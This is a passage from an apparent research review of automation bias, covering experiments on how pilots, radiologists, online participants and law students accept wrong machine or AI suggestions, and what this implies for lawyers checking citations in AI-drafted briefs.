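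In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, people whose computer had constant reliability again detected failures less well than those whose computer's reliability varied. But when watching the meters was the only task, both groups detected failures very efficiently. This is good evidence that complacency depends on having other tasks to do at the same time.

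### Following a wrong instruction

The cockpit computer could only fail to act, but an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 also tested what people do when a machine recommends the wrong action. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a target centred while responding to gauges and to waypoints on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map, which were on the same screen, were always right.

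The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

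The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. At the same gain and loss per event, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it was wrong about 20% of the time. A lawyer could likewise produce better briefs with an AI tool and still overlook errors that would have been obvious without it.

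On average, these students underrated the aid. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility for the task, tended to make more errors. The second belief had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had just done. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why such errors happen, and so lead to training or new procedures that address only some of the causes.

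### Rare weapons, tools and cancers

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced this result but found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their answers. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 17 other objects. Ten of them could not change their answers. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three frequencies. Many of the original misses therefore happened because people saw the tool only after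 pressing "absent". The average response took less than three seconds.

Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity may not generally cause high miss rates goes a little too far. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% when participants could correct their responses, and an experiment with ten people per group may be too small to establish whether such a rise is real.

The best evidence from professionals also suggests that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that only about 1% of all cases did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory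 in about three hours, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, 27% against 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A looser threshold for suspicion would increase both detections and false alarms, but it probably can't account for the whole improvement. Under a model with two equal bell curves, a rise in false alarms from 20% to 27% should raise the detection rate from 70% to about 77%, but it rose to 88%. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 cancers. Still, the radiologists may have looked more thoroughly in the laboratory, or something else about the session may have helped them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They could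 not have raised that frequency to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing.

Rarity did not have the same effect in every study. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and others in which prevalence did not change overall accuracy, though a reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted, as they would with a stricter threshold. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists reading X-rays became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields became more willing to. The effect of rarity may therefore depend on whether the reader knows what a normal case looks like.

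The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and others that included forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

### Radiologists with wrong AI suggestions

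In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
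|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But experience helped, especially when the AI overstated the danger. In those cases, the inexperienced readers followed the AI significantly more often than either of the more experienced groups did.

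The middle column shows that the radiologists also rejected some good advice. All three groups gave the wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI had suggested the right one. They were therefore not simply copying the AI, although they did accept a lot of its bad advice.

The study compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not readers with and without AI. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, some of the gap would have appeared without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to simulated advice, not to a product in use. The simulated advice was also wrong 30% of the time, a high rate that radiologists would have a chance to notice if they used such a system for months.

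Later experiments suggest that experience can protect people almost completely from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the result for very experienced readers is weak evidence that experts are immune.

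*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents at different stages of training. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with accurate ones. But even with accurate estimates, early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases, so part of their difficulty was a lack of skill.

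People with long experience of a task can also have long experience of a machine that works. Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, the reverse of the pattern in radiology. The residents probably did better because they could judge the image for themselves. A senior litigator reading a draft in an unfamiliar area of law may have plenty of professional experience but little ability to judge the draft independently.

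### Accountability and instructions to be careful

Lawyers are accountable for the filings they sign, which might make them more likely to check the contents. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different aspects of their performance on a simulated flight. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this among the evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability in work with machines.

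A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

The results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. One explanation for the difference between students and pilots is that students start with nothing at stake, while pilots already hold themselves responsible for the aircraft. If that is right, another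 signature or certification would add little for lawyers, who also already feel responsible for their work. Dratsch nevertheless suggests, in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias.

Telling people to be careful has generally not worked well. Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students. One group received the usual training, which said they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. A second group was told that they must check. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on screen with every instruction.

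Students who were told they must verify the aid's instructions followed 3.31 of the six wrong ones on average, which was not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who had the usual training. The on-screen prompt made no difference either. Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error.

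Fleck and Mitroff had also warned their participants that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. Participants who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. Mackworth likewise failed to improve detection by urging people to pay attention. These results suggest that a general duty of careful review, like the one in New York's model rule, will not reduce errors much by itself. Explaining how reviewers go wrong may work better, at least for false statements in the draft. It may not help reviewers notice authorities the draft leaves out, since the students kept making omission errors.

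### How much of this applies to a cite-check

Legal scholars were using this research well before language models could draft a brief. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation bias can lead government officials to accept a computer's suggested answer as final when they are supposed to review it. Citron was extrapolating from experiments like Skitka's, and applying those experiments to AI drafts is also an extrapolation.

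Mackworth's curve is only an analogy for a cite-check, because the lawyer sets the pace and the citation stays on the page. The slips that Fleck and Mitroff found are also only an analogy, because a lawyer who passes a citation and realises a moment later that it looked wrong can go back to it.

The effect of rarity is more likely to apply to lawyers. The radiologists Evans and colleagues tested were also experts examining still images at their own pace, and they missed far more cancers when cancer was rare. The size of the effect for citations is unknown. A lawyer can often settle whether a quotation is genuine by opening the opinion, whereas some cancers stay ambiguous however closely a radiologist examines the image. Rarity should therefore matter more when lawyers decide which citations to open than when they have the source in front of them.

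Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, knew the gauges were accurate, and still followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Checking takes a lawyer minutes instead of a glance, which should make it less likely. On the other hand, the students had only seconds to respond while also controlling a joystick, and no real aircraft was at risk. The general finding that people often follow a machine even when they have a better source probably applies to lawyers, but the 65% rate doesn't.

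Dratsch's experiment most resembles a different part of a lawyer's work, reading a long opinion to judge whether it supports the sentence in the draft. The radiologists likewise had no answer to look up and had to judge whether the evidence fitted the AI's conclusion. If the draft has already said what the case holds, the lawyer may read the opinion with that holding in mind and think it is there. This is a reason to expect lawyers to miss misgrounded citations even when they open the sources, and to expect specialists to catch more of them. The experiment is less relevant to invented cases, because checking whether a case exists requires little judgement.

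Legal drafts also contain many kinds of error, while most of these experiments had only one or a few kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an exception, an airport-scanner game with 78 different illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a lawyer who has learned to look for invented cases might overlook an altered date or a wrong pincite. The analogy is limited because an illegal item looks the same whoever packed the bag, and because a lawyer can work through a list of checks for each citation, which the players could not easily do.

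Parasuraman's participants watched a continuous display and had to divide their attention from second to second, and a malfunction they missed disappeared after ten seconds. Lawyers can finish revising the argument before they check the citations. The finding that competing work causes complacency should apply when they try to do both at once, which is a reason to do them separately. It is much more doubtful that varying reliability would keep lawyers alert. Participants could see a malfunction on the cockpit meters, but a lawyer who does not open the sources may never learn that the tool has become less reliable.

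The experiments probably underestimate how often lawyers miss content that an AI draft omits. When the aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce an event, the gauge or the map still showed it, and students without the aid noticed nearly every one. A controlling case that an AI draft omits is not on the page. We can therefore infer little about how often lawyers miss such a case from students' failure to notice visible events, except that having the machine's answer may stop lawyers from looking.

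The machines in these experiments also produced very little language. Most gave a short instruction, a category or a mark on an image, whereas an AI draft gives reasons in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such prose makes automation bias worse, but it identified no clinical study that had tested this directly.

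## Experiments on fluent AI answers and their citations

A chatbot writes confidently and often attaches sources, and both might affect how closely a reviewer checks its answer. Researchers have tested how people respond to each, in several cases by changing the wording or the citations while keeping the answer equally right or wrong. Most participants were members of the public answering short questions, a task that is closer to a cite-check than watching meters is, but still very different from reviewing a brief.

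### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a text. Psychologists think people use it as a rough guide to truth. Familiar statements are easier to process, and statements people have encountered before are more often true than false, so ease comes to feel like evidence of truth. People can be misled when a text is easy to read for reasons unrelated to its truth.

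Repetition can make a statement seem more true. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, an effect now called the illusion of truth. Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that the effect occurs even with falsehoods people know enough to reject. Legibility has a similar effect. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true slightly more often when the text stood out clearly from its background.

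Both effects could make an AI draft more believable. The draft reads like competent legal writing, and a lawyer who revises an argument repeatedly also rereads any invented holding in it. But a lawyer can open the cited opinion, while the trivia participants could not look anything up. Fluency should therefore matter most when the lawyer is deciding which citations to open.

A bolder claim is that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, pale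 italics.

Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined data from the original study with 16 replication attempts and found that a hard-to-read font slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. Printing a draft in such a font before the cite-check is therefore unlikely to help. The failed replications are not evidence against the illusion of truth, which concerns how true a statement seems, not how carefully people reason about it.

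### Length, explanations and expressed confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) comes closest to testing polish among the experiments on AI text. Participants read an explanation in one of three lengths and one of three degrees of certainty, the lowest being "I am not sure", then judged how likely the model's answer was to be correct. Uncertain wording lowered their confidence in the answer. Longer explanations raised it but did not change how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′* in signal detection theory).

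Even this does not isolate the effect of prose quality, because a longer explanation contains more statements, and readers may reasonably treat detail as evidence. The same problem affects the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real and relevant sources, some with both and some with neither.

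| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with so many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. When wrong answers came with both explanations and sources, most of the benefit of the sources disappeared.

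Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A careful reader can catch such a contradiction without opening any source, but participants still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones.

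People's confidence also tends to rise more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's explanations or retrieved passages were fairly confident even when they were wrong.

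*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found a sign of complacency in an experiment with 1,364 participants. Participants became more confident after seeing a model's answer, particularly if the model also stated how confident it was. Over ten rounds, those who were shown the model's confidence also began to give their own initial answers faster, before seeing the model's. They may have put less thought into questions they expected the model to answer.

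None of these experiments tested whether polished prose itself makes lawyers check less. Researchers would need to give lawyers the same brief with the same errors, once in good legal prose and once in clumsy prose, and record which opinions they opened. Good prose could plausibly reduce checking, but the evidence so far concerns extra explanation and expressed certainty in answers of about a paragraph.

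### Citations that few people open

Citations are easier to isolate, because researchers can add or remove them without changing the prose. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. The researchers, not ChatGPT, added these citations by running each answer through a Google search and attaching the top results or, for some participants, random links from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see the web address only by hovering over it.

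Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than relevant ones did. They concluded that citations increase trust even when random.

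That conclusion is probably right, but their data support it only weakly. Subtracting 0.27 from 0.39 leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations over no citations. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of roughly 0.11, so the true gain could be zero. The analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

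Participants rated answers with random links 0.27 points lower on average, but much of that gap probably came from chance differences between the people in each group. They could tell random links from relevant ones only by hovering over them, and they hovered on just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they hovered over random links, they still rated the answer 7.55 on average. So few checks, with such a mild reaction, could not have lowered the whole group's average by 0.27.

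*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives better evidence from a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults saw real answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Adding reference links increased trust and willingness to share the answer. The increase was about the same for valid links as for broken, invalid or hallucinated ones. It was larger among people without a college degree. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

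Li and Aral also coloured passages by how certain the AI was. This reduced trust even when the colours marked high-certainty passages as well as low-certainty ones. They measured trust, not the ability to spot errors, so the reduction could mean better judgement or just general suspicion. People who trusted an answer more clicked on it more but spent less time evaluating it.

Users also favour citations when they choose between AI answers. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of such choices, irrelevant citations had almost the same statistical weight (0.27) as citations that supported their claims (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The number of citations seems to have impressed these users, even when the sources were irrelevant.

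Experts may respond to citations differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers between AI answers to scientific questions. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, although answers citing a wider range of sources did slightly better. In a smaller set of 169 choices, people with doctoral-level training were less likely to prefer answers in which the numbers in the text did not match the reference list. They had access to the sources, but could have spotted such a mismatch without opening them. Lawyers, who also work with citations every day, may resemble these researchers more than they resemble the users in *Search Arena*. If so, a long string of authorities would impress them less, but they could still miss misgrounded citations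 that were neatly presented.

### Whether checking lowers trust or distrust prompts checking

Participants in Ding's experiment gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers had expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. On that account, people checked because they already doubted the answer, but some may have begun to doubt it only after hovering over a citation and seeing an irrelevant address. Participants rated each answer only once, after they had the chance to check it, so the ratings cannot show whether the doubt or the checking came first.

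Kim's experiment has the same problem, but its results may help separate the effect of reading a source from doubts participants already had. Participants who clicked a source rated the answer's justification lower than those who did not, by 0.25 points out of 7 when the answer was correct and by 0.79 when it was wrong. They clicked about equally often on correct and wrong answers, so they do not seem to have known beforehand which were wrong. The larger gap for wrong answers therefore probably came from what they read. The smaller gap for correct answers is easier to explain by existing doubts. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who has to check and collecting ratings before and after.

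A law firm most needs to know whether people doubt an answer before they open its sources. If lawyers open sources only when something looks wrong, they won't check a draft that looks right, however many links it contains. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, although each had four questions with sources.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source were still wrong most of the time, even though the sources were real and relevant. Some may have opened a page without finding the relevant passage. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of clicking, because the people who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with.

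Ding and colleagues found no significant fall in trust on the questions after participants checked a citation, even among those who had been shown random links. They also expected checking to decline over the ten questions but saw no clear change. This is weak evidence against verification fatigue because the typical session lasted only 17 minutes.

### Following a confident wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines how often people adopt an AI's answer when they could work it out themselves. The three main experiments used seven puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Most participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each puzzle and could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. Including a small additional online sample, the data cover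 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 points (reported as 15 in the abstract). These percentages include attempts in which people never consulted the chatbot, so they measure the effect of having it available.

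Summaries of this work quote different acceptance rates because they use different denominators. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong and followed it in 79.8% of those cases, which is about 42% of all the puzzles it got wrong. Across all the experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

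Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning giving up one's own reasoning, and distinguish it from automation bias. Their measure does not support so sharp a distinction, because they count every adoption of a wrong answer as surrender, even by people who thought about the puzzle first and were then persuaded. In practice they measured commission errors, as Skitka did with her cockpit aid.

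The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach on their own. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then reads the same answer from a chatbot has two reasons to believe it. A lawyer has no such prior reason to believe an invented case, but might have one to believe a misgrounded citation if it supports what the lawyer already hopes the law is. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluency makes surrender more likely, but they did not vary fluency.

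Having the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, time pressure reduced the success rate from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. But people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without (74.6%), so there is little sign that time pressure made them more credulous. A lawyer with an hour until the filing deadline might likewise distrust a citation but have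 no time to find a replacement.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

| Condition | No chatbot | Correct chatbot available | Wrong chatbot available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
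| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers after consulting the chatbot, from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Still, when the chatbot was wrong, the share of puzzles they solved was almost 19 percentage points lower with it available than without any chatbot.

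Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so either might have produced the improvement. Lawyers have a lot at stake but rarely get such feedback. If feedback produced most of the improvement, higher sanctions would not reproduce it.

### The effort of correcting a suggestion

A lawyer who rejects a citation has to find another authority or rewrite the argument, which is a reason to accept doubtful citations even when the source is easy to open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes extra effort.

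In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly extracted by AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Half the workers only had to mark incorrect figures, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

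Workers who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect and accepted more of the wrong ones. But they rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The safety report's summary is accurate but leaves this out. The extra work seems to have made workers less willing to mark figures as incorrect, without making them less accurate overall. For a lawyer, who loses more from a missed error than from a needless check, that reluctance would still be harmful.

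Beck and colleagues call the effect a "weak tendency", but typing a number takes far less work than replacing an authority on which an argument depends. The effect could be much larger in legal work, or a lawyer's sense of responsibility could cancel it. One remedy the researchers suggest is having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that nobody creates work for themselves by finding an error.

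A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. This is consistent with the results of Shaw and Nave, who paid for every correct answer and gave immediate feedback. The threat of court sanctions is more like the bonus than like those payments, because most workers will never receive the bonus and sanctions seldom reach any one lawyer. Workers who thought well of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall even though they rejected more correct ones. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong had no effect on later answers, but three is probably too few to make anyone complacent.

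Detection rates differed most by type of error. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. The swapped digits resemble an altered quotation, and the errors involving the rules resemble a misgrounded citation. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard the rules were for untrained workers more than trust in the AI.

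## Studies of law students and lawyers working with AI output

Most participants in the experiments above answered short questions that needed no legal training. The closest evidence on legal review comes from studies of law students working on court files, memos and research assignments. One of these studies measured how many faults the students caught with and without an AI tool.

### An assistant for checking debt-collection cases

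When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. Court staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented it, such as a claim filed too late. In one sample of 92 requests, six had such a defect, and the court rejected none of the six. Six cases are very few, but they show that professional reviewers with little time miss serious errors even when no AI is involved.

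Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to help with this review. For each requirement, the assistant searches the case file, which averages 55 pages, and copies relevant quotations and tables. Software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and briefly explains why, citing the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the page and see the cited passage in blue. The software check makes an invented quotation very unlikely to reach the reviewer, but the assistant can still misread a genuine one or overlook a page that contradicts it.

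The 66 participants were law students. They first completed 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court research attorney. Each student then reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the assistant's recommendations. Those who saw them judged the requirements more accurately, by 5.3 percentage points (a relative gain of 6.0%). They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49.

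Accuracy is a poor guide here, as in a cite-check, because most items have nothing wrong with them. Of the 1,428 judgements analysed in each group, only 89 concerned a requirement that the case failed. Someone who approved everything unread would have been right 93.8% of the time, slightly more often than the assisted students (93.6%) and well ahead of the unassisted ones (88.3%). The counts below, derived from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures, are more informative.

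| Requirement | Defects | Caught without / with assistant | Sound items wrongly rejected without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 / 31 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 / 12 | 26 / 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
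| Proof of agreement; sworn declaration | 0 | – | 17 / 7 |
| All seven | 89 | 67 / 75 | 145 / 77 |

The assistant helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Assisted students made 76 fewer mistakes, including 68 fewer wrongful rejections of sound items. They detected 84% of defects, compared with 75% without the assistant, but this difference is only eight defects, six of them from a single requirement, and could be chance.

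Still, the students caught more defects with assistance, and false alarms fell by almost half. Greater suspicion alone would have raised both. The students' sensitivity, *d′*, rose from about 1.9 to 2.6. The exception was the comparison of amounts, where the assisted students caught more defects but also rejected more sound items.

### How much the students over-relied on it

About 7% of the assistant's recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues used only these to measure over-reliance, counting the cases in which an assisted student followed the AI but an unassisted student judged the same requirement correctly. For example, a case would count if the assistant wrongly marked the requirement for a debtor's address as satisfied, and a student using it accepted that while a student working without it spotted the problem.

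The count includes some ordinary variation, because two students would sometimes disagree even if neither had assistance. The student who accepted the wrong recommendation might have missed the problem alone too. Comparing totals is fairer. If assisted students corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than unassisted students avoided on the same items, the assistant did some net harm on those items. Worledge and colleagues also made this comparison and found a general trend in that direction, with small differences for each requirement. Assisted students nevertheless caught most of the AI's mistakes.

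That is much better than in the experiments with cockpits and puzzles, where people followed most of the wrong advice they saw. The researchers in those experiments chose the errors, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave answers that people were already inclined to believe. Worledge's assistant made its own mistakes, and the students could open the evidence in seconds. The students also did not become significantly more confident with the assistant, unlike the people who used Shaw and Nave's chatbot.

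The students' corrections added little to the assistant's own accuracy. The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements, and the assisted students did about one percentage point better, a difference that was not statistically significant. A court that cared only about overall accuracy could use these figures to argue for removing the reviewer. That argument fails if some errors matter much more than others, and the experiment included too few serious defects to settle the question. Only 11 reviews involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Unassisted students caught eight of them and assisted students caught nine.

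The small number of defects also limits the finding on over-reliance. Automation bias matters most when a defect is present and the assistant misses it, and there can't have been many such cases among 89 defects. This experiment might not distinguish a system that let through one serious defect in five from one that let through one in twenty. The labels are also uncertain, since they came from law students working as research assistants, who disagreed on about one case in ten for several requirements. Worledge and colleagues took the majority view of three.

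The experimental conditions probably made both groups more careful than court staff. Participants had more than twice as long per case and answered an explicit list of questions that the court does not normally use. The website also marked unfinished items as satisfied, so running out of time could cause a miss regardless of the participant's judgement, though the average case took well under ten minutes. Finally, everyone used the assistant for a single session. Several months of correct recommendations might make someone complacent even if ten or twenty in a row do not.

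An earlier experiment supports the idea that AI help is safer when it directs people to the source. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-written summaries, AI highlighting or no assistance. Highlighting reduced the time they took by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Perhaps the students did not trust the summaries enough to skip the complaint, so the summaries only added to their reading.

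### Using AI at the start of a task and at the end

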